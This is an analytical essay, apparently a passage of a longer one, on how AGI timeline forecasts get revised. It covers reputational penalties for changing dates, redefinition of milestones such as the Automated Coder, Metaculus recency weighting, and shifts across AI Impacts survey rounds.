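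Changing the dates also did limited damage to the group's standing. 一色 (2026) (Isshiki), who edits the Japanese site Deep Insider, made the same comparison as the newspapers and reported a delay of about four years. He had thought *AI 2027* was close to fortune-telling, but he described the later dates as more realistic and recommended the new model as material for thought experiments. In July, the group gave Axios an early view of its next essay, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced the group by describing the influence of *AI 2027*. These two friendly receptions don't show how other readers reacted, particularly those who stopped paying attention after January.

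### Changing dates cheaply

Changing a date might be easier if people expected it to change regularly. In April, the AI Futures Project said it tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. A scheduled update is not an admission that something has gone wrong, and forecasters who keep the same date have to explain that too. The group's updates also list the inputs that changed. It is probably easier to write that a doubling time has fallen from five and a half months to four than to admit being wrong.

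The schedule has already slipped. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came out in August, more than four months later. The group said that other publications and changes to the model had delayed it. The dates had barely moved, so there is little reason to suspect that the group delayed the update to avoid embarrassment, but a forecaster who can postpone an update can still choose a convenient time to publish it.

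A schedule also does nothing to reduce people's wish to seem consistent to themselves. Falk and Zimmermann's model allows for this, since the audience can be the person making the decision. The August update acknowledges that its authors might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, although Lifland had already seen the output of a simplified model.

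On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Each January he assesses them but doesn't change them. One is that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will come no earlier than 2048.

An unchanged date on Brooks's list is not evidence of stickiness, because he isn't claiming it is still his best estimate. He cannot quietly move a prediction to keep it from failing, and readers can see how his 2018 judgment has held up. To learn what he believes now, they have to look at his comments instead of the dates. A forecaster could also leave old predictions in place for scoring and publish new ones next to them. The history the AI Futures Project published in January comes close to this.

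Elon Musk has changed his dates repeatedly with little visible damage. In May 2022, he wrote that he would be surprised if AGI didn't arrive by 2029. In April 2024, he said AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come the next year, or within two years. At Davos in January 2026, he said it might come by the end of that year and no later than the next. The last two statements, almost two years apart, both put it a year or two away. He had made similar promises about self-driving cars for most of the previous decade, yet he remained one of the most quoted people in AI.

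John and colleagues' results suggest one reason. Musk usually gives a new date as confidently as the old one, without presenting it as a correction, so his audience doesn't see him back down. His supporters may also value confidence more than accuracy, as participants did when choosing a motivational speaker. And people judge Musk mainly on his companies, whereas they judge a small forecasting group on its forecasts. His case shows that changing a date doesn't always hurt a forecaster's reputation, but it is poor evidence about researchers, who are known for fewer other things.

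### Too little movement or a late jump

Reputation makes dates move either too little or merely too late, depending on what the audience penalises. If it penalises every change equally, regardless of size, a forecaster will save up small changes and announce them together. If it penalises larger changes more, the forecaster has a reason to trim every revision.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster's private estimate starts at 2045 and moves two years earlier every year. Stating a different date carries a penalty equal to the square of the gap in years, so a four-year gap adds 16 points. Changing the stated date carries a second penalty, which takes one of three forms: 25 points for any change, 4 points per year of change, or the square of the change in years. Every year, the forecaster chooses the stated date with the lowest total penalty, without thinking ahead.

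| Year | Private estimate | Stated date, 25 points for any change | Stated date, 4 points per year of change | Stated date, square of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2043 | 2045 | 2045 | 2044 |
| 2 | 2041 | 2045 | 2043 | 2042.5 |
| 3 | 2039 | 2039 | 2041 | 2040.8 |
| 4 | 2037 | 2039 | 2039 | 2038.9 |
| 5 | 2035 | 2039 | 2037 | 2036.9 |
| 6 | 2033 | 2033 | 2035 | 2035.0 |

With a flat cost, the forecaster says nothing for two years and then moves six years at once to the private estimate. With a cost per year of change, the stated date is always two years too late. With a squared cost, the stated date follows the earlier partial adjustment formula with λ = 0.5 and ends up about two years behind.

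The flat cost is the hardest to detect. Nordhaus's test, applied to the six revisions made under it, gives a slope of −0.5, which would suggest overreaction. An observer checking the record in year 3 or year 6 would find the forecaster completely up to date.

The three costs also lead to different results once the news stops. Under the squared cost, the stated date keeps moving until it has nearly caught up with the private estimate. Under the cost per year of change, it stays two years away from that estimate permanently. Under the flat cost, it stays where it was, which could be up to five years away. A late jump is therefore not guaranteed, because the gap may never grow large enough to justify one.

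The January coverage looks more like a fixed penalty, one that doesn't depend on the size of the change. Newspapers ignored Kokotajlo's changes in August and November, then treated another small one as a reversal when it came with a new model. They based the size of the reversal on the famous year and a misreading, so trimming the January revision by six months would hardly have helped him. Other forecasters who expect the same treatment would probably wait and then make a large change. Kokotajlo, however, had been posting his smaller changes as he made them.

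A jump in someone's date can mean that they have just learned something important or that they put off an earlier update. The reasons they give can help to show which. A forecaster who moves their date by five years and cites a result from last month may have responded promptly. One who cites trends that were already clear two years earlier was probably late, although the delay could come from inattention as easily as from embarrassment.

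A better test would compare what the same people say in public and in private. If concern for reputation keeps forecasters from changing their dates, they should revise sooner in an anonymous survey than under their own names, as the face-saving experiment implies. The anonymous answers to the AI Impacts survey did change a lot between 2022 and 2023, but most respondents had no published date to defend. Researchers could measure the effect directly by asking well-known forecasters for a confidential date alongside their public one, and could keep each forecaster's answer private by releasing only the average gap.

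## Changing the milestone while keeping the year

A forecaster who doesn't want to announce a new year can keep the old one and change the milestone. Someone can keep saying "AGI by 2035" while using "AGI" to mean a more capable system, or a less capable one, than before. Most people who do this probably don't mean to mislead anyone, since the meaning of the term has shifted for nearly everybody as AI systems have improved. But it makes a series of published dates hard to interpret, because the dates may refer to different milestones.

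### Splitting a revision in two

Raising the bar for AGI pushes a date later and lowering it brings the date nearer, even if the forecaster has learned nothing. To separate this effect from a real change of mind, an outsider needs a number that forecasters rarely publish, which is the date they would give today for the old milestone. The stated revision then splits into two parts:

stated revision = change of view + change of definition

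change of view = today's date for the old milestone − old date for the old milestone

change of definition = today's date for the new milestone − today's date for the old milestone

Suppose a forecaster said in 2022 that an AI able to do any office job as well as a typical worker would arrive in 2035. In 2026 she publishes a date for a different milestone. The table shows four things she might do, with changes measured in years.

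| What she does in 2026 | Today's date for the 2022 milestone | Date she publishes | Change of view | Change of definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raises the bar to top experts and keeps the year | 2030 | 2035 | −5 | +5 |
| Lowers the bar to routine clerical work and keeps the year | 2039 | 2035 | +4 | −4 |
| Raises the bar to top experts and moves the year | 2035 | 2040 | 0 | +5 |
| Lowers the bar to routine clerical work and moves the year | 2035 | 2031 | 0 | −4 |

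A forecaster who changes her milestone but keeps the year appears not to have changed her mind, even though she now expects the original milestone five years sooner or four years later than before. If she moves the year to fit the new milestone, newspapers could report a change of mind that never happened.

The split affects any measurement of stickiness. Suppose the evidence between 2022 and 2026 warranted moving the original milestone from 2035 to 2028. If she adopted a harder milestone and kept the year, her date for the original milestone has moved five of those seven years, so k in the partial-adjustment formula is about 0.7. Anyone comparing only her published years would calculate a k of zero.

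An outsider could also ask what date she would have given in 2022 for the new milestone, and use that to measure the effect of the definition change. The two methods can give different answers, because the gap she expects between the milestones may have changed. A forecaster who comes to believe that AI will rapidly improve itself will expect expert-level systems to follow ordinary ones more closely than before. Asking for her current date for the old milestone is the better method, since she only has to report a current belief. Her memory of what she thought in 2022 would be influenced by what has happened since.

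### Guessing the gap between two milestones

The AI Impacts survey suggests that if a forecaster doesn't give a current date for the old milestone, estimating one from the two definitions can give a badly wrong answer. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL) covers every occupation. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so anyone who expects HLMI in a given year should expect FAOL at about the same time.

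The 2023 respondents' median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. The 2023 respondents were more consistent about the early years, giving HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years later.

The survey team doesn't know why. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have taken FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers, though the question told them to consider feasibility and not adoption. That misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the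 FAOL estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of their review and human researchers checked it, so the slip doesn't prove much about how a person would read the question.)

A researcher who gave 2047 in one interview and 2116 in another might therefore not have changed their mind. For the same reason, analysts should not adjust one forecaster's date by the gap between other people's answers to two questions. To compare the dates, they need the forecaster to answer the original question again, with the same wording.

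### Three milestones called AGI

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The early wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* defined AGI as a single system that could pass four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

- It had to hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
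- It had to score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader works out what a pronoun refers to.
- It had to beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
- It had to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The text described this as arguably a lower bar than human parity. The question later got a more modest title to match, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020).

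The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which lists the same criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions to try to identify it as a machine. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. On a broad set of exam questions it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject, and it must solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

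Neither comes close to the definition that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

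| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Expert panel's AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human standard | Typical college-educated person | At least some humans | 90th-percentile professional |
| Physical work | None | Assembling a model car | None |
| Limit on cost | None | None | Five times human labour |
| What settles it | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a vote by the question's author and two experts | The same | More than half the panel agreeing that AGI exists |
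| Median date | October 2027 (given in October 2025) | June 2033 (given in October 2025) | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (given in spring 2026) |

These milestones differ in kind as well as difficulty. An AI with no robot body could meet the panel's definition, and so replace the best lawyers and accountants, but fail the Metaculus question because it couldn't assemble a model car. A clumsy but versatile robot might satisfy the Metaculus question without meeting the panel's definition. A forecaster who moved from one milestone to the other would have to give a date for each, because there is no single scale for measuring the difference between them.

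The panel's 2050 is also a conditional median. Panellists gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree AGI existed before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. The unconditional median is the date by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The panel put half of that probability before 2050 and three quarters before 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because it combines medians that may come from different panellists. Comparing 2050 directly with the Metaculus dates would make the panel's forecast look several years earlier than it was.

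A footnote to the institute's summary defines the milestone in yet another way, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but doing so on "the vast majority" of tasks overall is probably easier than on 90% of the tasks in every occupation. If a later round adopted this wording, it would be hard to tell how much of any change in the median came from a change in the panel's views.

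Differing definitions don't explain the whole gap between 2033 and 2050, because Metaculus users and the panel are different people. Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement over AGI dates comes from differing definitions, but that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data still disagree a lot.

### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the word AGI. The group says in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it uses the term only as a loose label for a set of milestones, and it gives dates for precisely defined ones instead. It also replaced its main milestone from the time of *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder, with the Automated Coder (AC), which only has to replace a leading company's existing coding staff. The superhuman coder had to be as productive as that staff would be if every coder were as good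 as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.

In April 2025, Eli Lifland gave 2030 for the superhuman coder. At the start of 2026 he gave early 2032 for AC, a date about a year and a half later, but AC is the easier milestone. With his inputs, the group's new model put AC in late 2030 and the superhuman coder around the start of 2032, roughly a year apart. If his own dates had the same gap, he would have given early 2033 for the superhuman coder. By the bookkeeping rule, his view had therefore moved by about two and a half years, a year more than the change in his stated dates.

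The group reran the old milestone through the new model and showed the results side by side. With every input at its median, the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The definition was the same in both, and the group split the five-year difference by cause. About two years came from a smaller expected speed-up from AI that automates part of AI research, and about one year each from slower growth in computing and staff, from treating experiments as a separate constraint, and from new estimates of other inputs. Only 0.6 years came directly from measured AI progress being slower than the group had expected. Most of the change came from correcting the model, so even a changed date for a fixed milestone can be weak evidence of how a forecaster responds to news.

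Daniel Kokotajlo's change in April 2026 is harder to classify. The group's model estimated the arrival date of AC partly by extrapolating the time horizon, a measure published by the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had assumed that AC would need an 80% success rate on three-year tasks. He cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that winter, had impressed him.

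AC still meant an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. He had changed only his estimate of the benchmark score that such an AI would reach. If a model proves more useful than its score suggests, a lower score may be enough. The effect therefore belongs under change of view rather than redefinition.

Even so, the requirement leaves a forecaster almost as much freedom as a vague definition does. Nobody can check it until AC arrives, and in December Kokotajlo had wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether AC would need a 100-year one. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which would take nearly three and a half years on a steady trend at the four months per doubling he assumed in April. A forecaster could keep almost any date in that range by choosing a suitable requirement.

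Kokotajlo's cut had a much smaller effect. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months of progress at four months per doubling. He had also just shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and at the old rate the same cut would have removed nearly nine months. The share of the shift due to the lower requirement therefore depends on which change one counts first. Either way, it explains no more than about half of the year-and-a-half shift in his AC date, and probably less, because his model has the horizon growing faster as AC approaches. The AI Futures Project did not publish a breakdown of the two effects. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount, and the group reported no such cut for him.

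Cutting the requirement also moved the date earlier, as did the rest of the evidence. Someone protecting an old date would have raised the requirement as the trend sped up.

By August, the group had reduced the problem by relying mostly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo put AC at an uplift of 20, while the group's full model implied 32. On his simple extrapolation, in which uplift minus one doubles every five months, going from 20 to 32 takes only three and a half months. Disagreement about what AC requires therefore matters less than it did with time horizons, but disagreement about the present uplift and its growth matters a great deal.

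Kokotajlo's older dates don't show how much of the change in his forecasts came from a change of milestone. The AI Futures Project history of his AGI medians begins with Metaculus forecasts about human-level AI, which the group reads as a median of about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. The entry for November 2020 is 2030, but he had given that year for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. The 2027 date he gave in November 2023 was for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The history treats all of these as dates for TED-AI. He may well have had something like that in mind throughout, and the group says he did in 2018. But the steepest drop, from 2050 to 2030 within 2020, came when the wording changed, and he didn't give dates for both milestones at the time.

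### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some people define AGI loosely enough to conclude that it has already arrived. Andy Matuschak, a designer and researcher, calls GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because, he says, it matches or beats a well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. He describes the view as somewhat controversial and says that any date for AGI depends on the definition. Someone who had forecast AGI for 2023 could cite him as support, unless they had defined AGI as an AI that could hold down a job.

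The Metaculus question on weakly general AI makes it harder to claim success early because it requires one unified system to pass all four of its tests. When a user opened the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. By the end of that October, the median was two years away. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as met, leaving only the Atari game. (The article is a short summary of his post on X, so the details are uncertain.) A forecaster who had named October 2025 could have called that close enough, but Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4. One Manifold trader had bet against 2025 because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system.

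Another trader there objected that the market left the decision to biased "industry experts" and asked for something testable. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, complains that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify it by setting a much lower bar than human-level ability at any intellectual task. It says this misleads students about what to study and chief executives about what to invest in. Still, in late October 2025, Metaculus users gave only a 1% chance that a major lab would claim to have developed AGI that year.

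At OpenAI, the definition of AGI has had financial stakes. The company's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed on a different test, which was whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". That October, the companies changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. An executive who predicts AGI by some year could therefore mean a capability, a profit or a panel's verdict, and these could come many years apart.

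### Refinement or rescue

Changing a definition is often right, because a system can pass a test meant to identify general intelligence without being generally intelligent. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* declares the Turing test defunct and calls for a new one. If Mollick's count is right, GPT-3 met the Winograd standard years before any system could do an ordinary office job. A forecaster who had treated that test as a sign of AGI learned that it was a poor one, and keeping the old definition for consistency would have meant announcing AGI when almost nobody thought it had arrived.

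The same argument can serve as an excuse for keeping a date. A sceptic who has said "not before 2050" can find a flaw in every test that an AI passes, and an enthusiast whose year has come can decide that an existing chatbot is good enough to count as AGI. Their reasons may be true, so readers have to judge from how forecasters make the change whether they are refining a milestone or protecting a date.

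The best sign that a change of milestone is legitimate is that the forecaster keeps giving dates for the old one. Metaculus kept its four tests under a more modest name and added a harder question alongside them, so earlier forecasts kept their meaning. The AI Futures Project published a new date for its old milestone, the superhuman coder. If a forecaster drops the old milestone without giving a current date for it, readers can't tell how far the forecaster's view has moved.

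A change of definition is also more suspect when it comes just after a system passes the test, or just as the predicted year runs out. A change made years before the date, or before a particular result, can't have been chosen to fit the outcome. A late change can still be justified, because passing a test can expose its faults. The reason given should then be about the test itself, regardless of the effect on the date. For example, someone could check the claim that the system learned the answers from its training data, whereas "it doesn't feel like AGI" could be used to defend any date.

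When a forecaster honestly refines their definition of AGI, the published year should usually move, because there is no reason for the new definition to exactly offset the change in their views. One exact offset may be a coincidence, but a forecaster who redefines AGI three times in ten years and says 2035 each time has probably been choosing the definition to suit the year. An outsider could test this by asking for the forecaster's current estimate under each of the three old definitions.

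## How survey and platform medians have moved

Surveys and forecasting platforms mostly avoid the problem of a changing milestone because they keep asking about the same written definition. But the group of respondents changes as people join, leave or lose interest, and the published date also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. The date can therefore move by years even if no respondent changes their mind, or stay almost the same when many do.

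### The arithmetic of a crowd

Suppose that in 2020 a platform held 100 forecasts of the year AGI will arrive, spread evenly from 2035 to 2055. If every forecast counts equally, the median is 2045. News then leads 40 of the forecasters, also spread evenly across that range, to move their dates ten years earlier. The other 60 have stopped visiting the site. The 40 now cover 2025 to 2045, and the 60 still cover 2035 to 2055. The new median is 2041, because 32 of the first group and 18 of the second have a date before then.

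The median has moved four of the ten years, which gives a k of 0.4 in the partial-adjustment formula, even though no individual forecaster adjusted partially. The median would be the same if all 100 forecasters had each moved four years.

A crowd's median date can also move when nobody changes their mind. If 40 new people with dates spread from 2025 to 2045 join the original 100, the median moves from 2045 to early 2042. A newspaper would probably report that forecasters had shortened their timelines, although the crowd had only gained people with short timelines.

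How far a group's median moves also depends on how the forecasts are combined. Suppose two forecasters each assume a constant hazard rate, and their medians are 10 and 50 years away. The average of the two medians is 30 years. Averaging their probabilities year by year instead gives a combined curve that reaches 50% after about 20 years, because the first forecaster supplies most of the early probability. If the second forecaster then cuts their median from 50 years to 30, the average of the medians drops by ten years, but the median of the combined curve drops by less than four. The combined curve responds weakly when the people with the latest dates revise them, even if their revisions are large.

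### How Metaculus treats old forecasts

Metaculus describes its "Community Prediction" as the median of its users' forecasts, weighted by recency. Newer forecasts count for more, so the 60 absent people in the example would have less influence than in an unweighted median. If the 40 revised forecasts counted double, the median would be 2039 instead of 2041.

Metaculus's weights rise much more steeply than that. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. The 40 newest forecasts in the example therefore carry 92% of the total weight, and the median falls to late 2035, a drop of almost the full ten years. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the newest 250 forecasts carry about 96% of the weight. Metaculus says it designed the formula "to respond to big changes in forecaster opinion" while remaining fairly insensitive to outliers. Forecasters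 who never return have very little influence on the median, as long as enough others keep forecasting.

Metaculus lets users "reaffirm" a forecast, which means entering the same value again with the current date. Recency weighting counts a reaffirmed forecast as new, whether or not the user reconsidered it. The weighting therefore reduces the effect of inattention but not the effect of anchoring.

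Users can also withdraw their forecasts. In an example on the site, three people forecast the probability of an event over five days. Alex says 80%, Bailey says 60%, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The Community Prediction is 60% while all three forecasts stand, and drops to 50% when Bailey withdraws at the end of the third day. Alex's forecast from the first day still counts on the fifth. Withdrawals don't alter the earlier part of the chart, so it shows a ten-point fall even though nobody changed their estimate.

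A question about AGI isn't scored until it resolves, so someone who entered 2045 in 2020 and forgot about it has lost no points so far. On a question about next week's weather or next month's election, a forecaster who leaves a bad number unchanged soon loses points.

The answer scale also limits what the crowd can express. Metaculus date questions have bounds that are either open or closed. Forecasters can put probability beyond an open bound, without saying where beyond it, but with a closed bound they must fit all their probability inside the range. If a scale closed at 2100, a forecaster who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving later or never would have to spread that 20% over earlier years. The Forecasting Research Institute's condition that AGI arrives before 2100 has the same effect on its expert panel's date.

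Users build each forecast by combining up to five bell-like curves (logistic distributions), each with its own weight. A single logistic distribution is symmetrical on an evenly spaced axis, but a considered AGI forecast usually has a long tail of late dates. A forecaster in a hurry who uses only one will tend to misstate either the tail or the middle.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't bias the later ones. But the two AGI questions opened in 2020, and most of the roughly 1,800 or 1,900 people who have answered each could see the crowd's date before entering their own, unless they had chosen to hide it. Suppose the displayed date is 2045, every forecaster's own estimate becomes 2035, and each gives the crowd half the weight. They all enter 2040. When they next return, they see 2040 and enter 2037 or 2038. It is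 sensible for any one forecaster to give weight to other people's views, but if all of them do it, the crowd's date moves only part of the way to 2035 with each update, even though everyone already believes 2035.

### Metaculus' two AGI dates since 2020

The Metaculus AGI date drifted later throughout 2021, then moved sharply earlier in 2022 and 2023. In early 2022, Scott Alexander wrote that the Metaculus date matched Ajeya Cotra's median of 2052. By October 2025, the median on the harder Metaculus question, which includes assembling a model car, was June 2033. If Alexander was quoting that question, its median moved almost twenty years earlier in less than four years.

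A median normally moves later when a year passes without AGI, so the drift in 2021 isn't in itself evidence of a mistake. But there was a good deal of evidence in 2021 that AI models kept improving as developers made them larger. Forecasters who took that evidence seriously would have had a reason to offset the drift, but the crowd as a whole didn't offset it.

The news that most obviously explains the fall came in the first five months of 2022. Google published PaLM, a very large language model, and OpenAI published the image generator DALL-E 2. DeepMind published Chinchilla, a study of how much data a language model of a given size needs, and Flamingo, which could answer questions about pictures. It also published Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Gato was directly relevant to the Metaculus questions, which require one unified system to do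 several unrelated tasks.

People who plotted the series disagreed about when the fall began. On one reading, it began in December 2021, before any of these releases. A possible cause that early is chain-of-thought prompting, in which users get better answers by having a model write out its reasoning, and which researchers were beginning to notice around then. On another reading, the series is too noisy to date the turn to a month, because some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later arrival dates than those made at the end of 2021. The series can also be read as one steep drop in early 2022 followed by a slow, noisy decline, which would look more like a reaction to a burst of news than a crowd gradually catching up.

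A linear fit to the platform's median AGI date from 2022 onwards shows it moving 16 years earlier per year. If that trend had continued, the median would have reached the present on 31 October 2023, implying that AGI had arrived. Forecasters on the platform cannot have expected this, since anyone who did should have immediately moved their forecast to that date. Those who thought the median was likely to fall by even a few more years also had reason to move their forecasts earlier immediately, unless they saw some chance of a large move in the other direction.

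New participants may have contributed to the fall, since AI was attracting much more attention in 2022 and recency weights give newcomers more influence than regulars. The published median doesn't show how much of the fall came from newcomers and how much from people changing their minds. Recalculating it from the individual forecasts of people who had taken part before 2022 would help separate the two. Anchoring can't explain the speed of the fall, though it may explain some of the delay before it.

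Both questions have moved much less since 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the easier question, on "weakly general" AI, and October 2032 for the harder one.

| When read | Weakly general AI | Distance | First general AI system | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1 year 8 months | | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years | June 2033 | 7 years 8 months |
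| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2 years 1 month | October 2032 | 6 years 3 months |

The date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in 11 months, more than the 11 months expected with a constant hazard rate and no news. On that simple model, the crowd's implied chance of the milestone arriving in any given year fell from 34% to 28%. Over the nine months from October, the date for the harder milestone moved eight months earlier, and its implied yearly chance rose from about 9% to about 10%.

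General news about AI, or a general reluctance to change forecasts, should have affected both dates in the same way, so the difference probably lies in the questions. By Ethan Mollick's count, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was the only test AI systems had left to pass for the weakly general milestone. Progress on office work or programming doesn't tell forecasters much about when someone will build one system that plays the game and also passes the other tests. If no one is trying, each month without an attempt is a reason to move the date later. Forecasters who did so were responding correctly to the question as written, but their date has become a poor guide to what they think of AI progress.

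Stale forecasts may also have contributed a little, and they would have made the date too early. Metaculus' weights give the oldest forecasts almost no influence, but a year-old forecast may still count, and some of its probability may lie in months that have since passed. Suppose probability in past months makes up 10% of the pooled curve. The published median then falls where another 40 of the remaining 90 points have accumulated, which is 44% of the way through the probability assigned to future dates. The correct median, at 50%, is later. As new forecasts replace the old ones, the published date moves later even if no active forecaster changes their mind.

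FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared the Metaculus date with those of fourteen well-known forecasters, including FutureSearch. It used a looser definition, the automation of most purely cognitive work, and included anyone whose own definition was close enough. Most dates moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, the Metaculus community, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved their dates later. From January to April 2026, everyone who updated moved their date earlier.

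The crowd and several individuals shifted to later AGI dates at about the same time, which suggests that they were reacting to the same news or to one another. A crowd anchored to an old number would more likely have kept moving its forecast earlier through 2025 as it gradually caught up with news from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is rough because FutureSearch rounded the dates of the forecasts to four points in time, and the count of forecasters who moved to earlier dates leaves out those who didn't update in early 2026.

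### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts collects new answers for every survey, so its surveys contain no stale forecasts. It has asked AI researchers four times when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, most recently in December 2024, but it did not publish that round until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reported the results in early October.

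| Survey | Researchers in the sample | Median date for HLMI | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, but Sarma and colleagues give 2060, which also fits the 13-year shift that Grace and colleagues reported for 2023. This one-year difference is small compared with how much analysts' choices can affect the figure. Each surveyed researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's three points and combine the curves, and that both steps require choices.

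Some respondents' medians are extrapolated from the fitted curve. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 15% chance within 20 years and a 40% chance within 50, the longest period the survey asked about. The median then lies more than 50 years away. A constant hazard rate that matches the last answer puts it 68 years away, while a rate that rises smoothly to match both answers puts it about 64 years away. The choice of curve affects the date more than it affects changes between surveys, as long as analysts make the same choice each time.

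Researchers' timelines for HLMI shortened somewhat between 2016 and 2022, though the median date hardly moved. Six years had passed without HLMI, so if the hazard rate were constant, researchers who had learned nothing would have said 2067 in 2022. Saying 2060 required a hazard rate about a fifth higher than in 2016. AI research changed a great deal in those six years, and a rise of a fifth may have been too little. Two surveys can't show whether researchers moved steadily or went one way and came back. Another group surveyed AI researchers in 2019, but according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so its results can't fill the gap.

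The big jump, 13 years, came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, but the sample also changed. The first two surveys invited recent authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more publication venues, so some of the shift could have come from inviting different researchers. Recalculating the 2023 date for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone would test this.

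The researchers' dates for full automation of labour (FAOL) suggest that the shift was mostly real. The median for FAOL was 142 years away in 2022, 93 years away in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 74 years away in 2024. The FAOL date moved earlier by 48 years and then 18, compared with 13 and 5 for HLMI, but the time remaining shrank by similar proportions. It fell by more than a third for both milestones between 2022 and 2023, then by a fifth for FAOL and a quarter for HLMI. That would happen if researchers had raised the yearly chance of both milestones by a similar factor, as they might after one large piece of news about AI in general. A new mix of researchers who were more optimistic overall could produce the same pattern, but not between 2023 and 2024, because those two surveys used the same six venues.

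Partial adjustment would also produce a move of 13 years followed by one of five. On that reading, λ is 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.4, and with no further news the date would settle at about 2039. But two revisions aren't enough to distinguish slow adjustment from a large surprise followed by a smaller one, and there was plenty of fresh news in 2024.

Fresh samples are a serious limitation here because they don't track how individuals revise their dates. Suppose every researcher picks a date on first hearing of AGI and never changes it, and one third of those invited to each survey are new to the field. If the established researchers all say 2060 and the new ones all say 2040, the average moves almost seven years earlier without anyone changing their mind. The field has grown quickly, so some of this has probably happened. It is also possible that every researcher revises their date promptly but changes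 in who is surveyed hide it.

Most of the researchers had no published date to protect or adjust from, but they may have known the survey's earlier results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, notes that the 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed in the world the following year. A respondent in 2022 who remembered its median of 2061 could have used that as a starting point, and the 2022 median was within two years of it. Any such anchoring didn't prevent the median from moving 13 years in the next survey.

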